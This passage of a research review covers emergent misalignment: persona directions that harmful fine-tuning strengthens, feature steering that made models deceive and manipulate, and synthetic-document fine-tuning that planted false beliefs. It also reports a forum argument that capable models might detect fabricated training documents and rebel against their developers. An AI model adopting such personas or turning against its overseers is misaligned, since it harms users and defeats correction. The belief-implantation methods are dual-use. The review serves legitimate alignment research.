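Many researchers think that a pretrained model can already imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens the malicious ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a direct test of this. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common, and that existed before any fine-tuning. For a single direction u of length 1, the component of the activations h along it can be removed with

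h′ = h − (h · u)u

Removing the components along all these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding the directions to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects worsened the broad misalignment. Varied examples help a model learn a general rule, whether the rule is good or bad.

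*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) likewise found internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, while adjusting them in misaligned models reduced misbehavior almost to normal levels. Fine-tuning on human-written documents associated with these features did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses with the same content did. Text about bad behavior may therefore have less effect than examples of the assistant behaving badly, which matches Li and colleagues' finding that documents about good conduct work best when followed by demonstrations.

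Another explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* attributes to Soligo and colleagues (2026), is that models become broadly misaligned because a general change is easier for training to find than one limited to a single subject. This is compatible with the persona explanation, since strengthening one existing character may be the easiest change available. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes the research on personas for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines how similarly the original model represents different prompts, and whether that similarity makes the spread of misbehavior less surprising.

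Some of the spread may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and from these could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterward. If this works for other models and datasets, developers could use it to find likely failures before they train on risky data.

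### Whether models will distrust fabricated documents

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that synthetic documents about admirable AIs might work on today's models but backfire on more capable ones, though its author calls the argument speculative. Capable models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events in these documents. A model could conclude that its developers had fabricated part of its picture of the world because they did not trust it. Many fictional characters discover such a deception and rebel, as in *The Matrix*, and the model might identify with them.

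Commenters on the post objected that a model could resent the documents only if it understood its situation while reading them or remembered them in detail later. By then it would have seen many other synthetic documents, so it would have little reason to resent these in particular. The post's author answered that stories presented as news make claims about the world, unlike synthetic mathematics exercises. The author also supported a suggestion to tell the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for.

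The closest test is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model accepted the claim equally strongly whether the documents attributed it to real institutions, invented ones or none. Agreement among the documents and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, and asking what it really believed, weakened the belief only slightly. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

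Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were much less stable. The model might use the false law to solve a problem but identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. Its internal representations of such claims also differed from those of true claims it had learned. The claim that AIs never deceive anyone might be similarly unstable in a model trained on accounts of real AI misconduct.

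These experiments measured belief in facts, not whether a model came to distrust its developers. They also used only about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion in Tice and colleagues' pretraining data. The results therefore weaken the objection's claim that models give less weight to documents from doubtful sources, but they don't settle the rest of the objection.

Developers may not need to pass the documents off as real. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' training stories were clearly fictional, and 14 million tokens of them still reduced misbehavior in the honeypot tests. A model can learn from a story without believing it happened, but the model may also treat the principles as belonging only to a character. After training on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe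 themselves. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a publicly released model.
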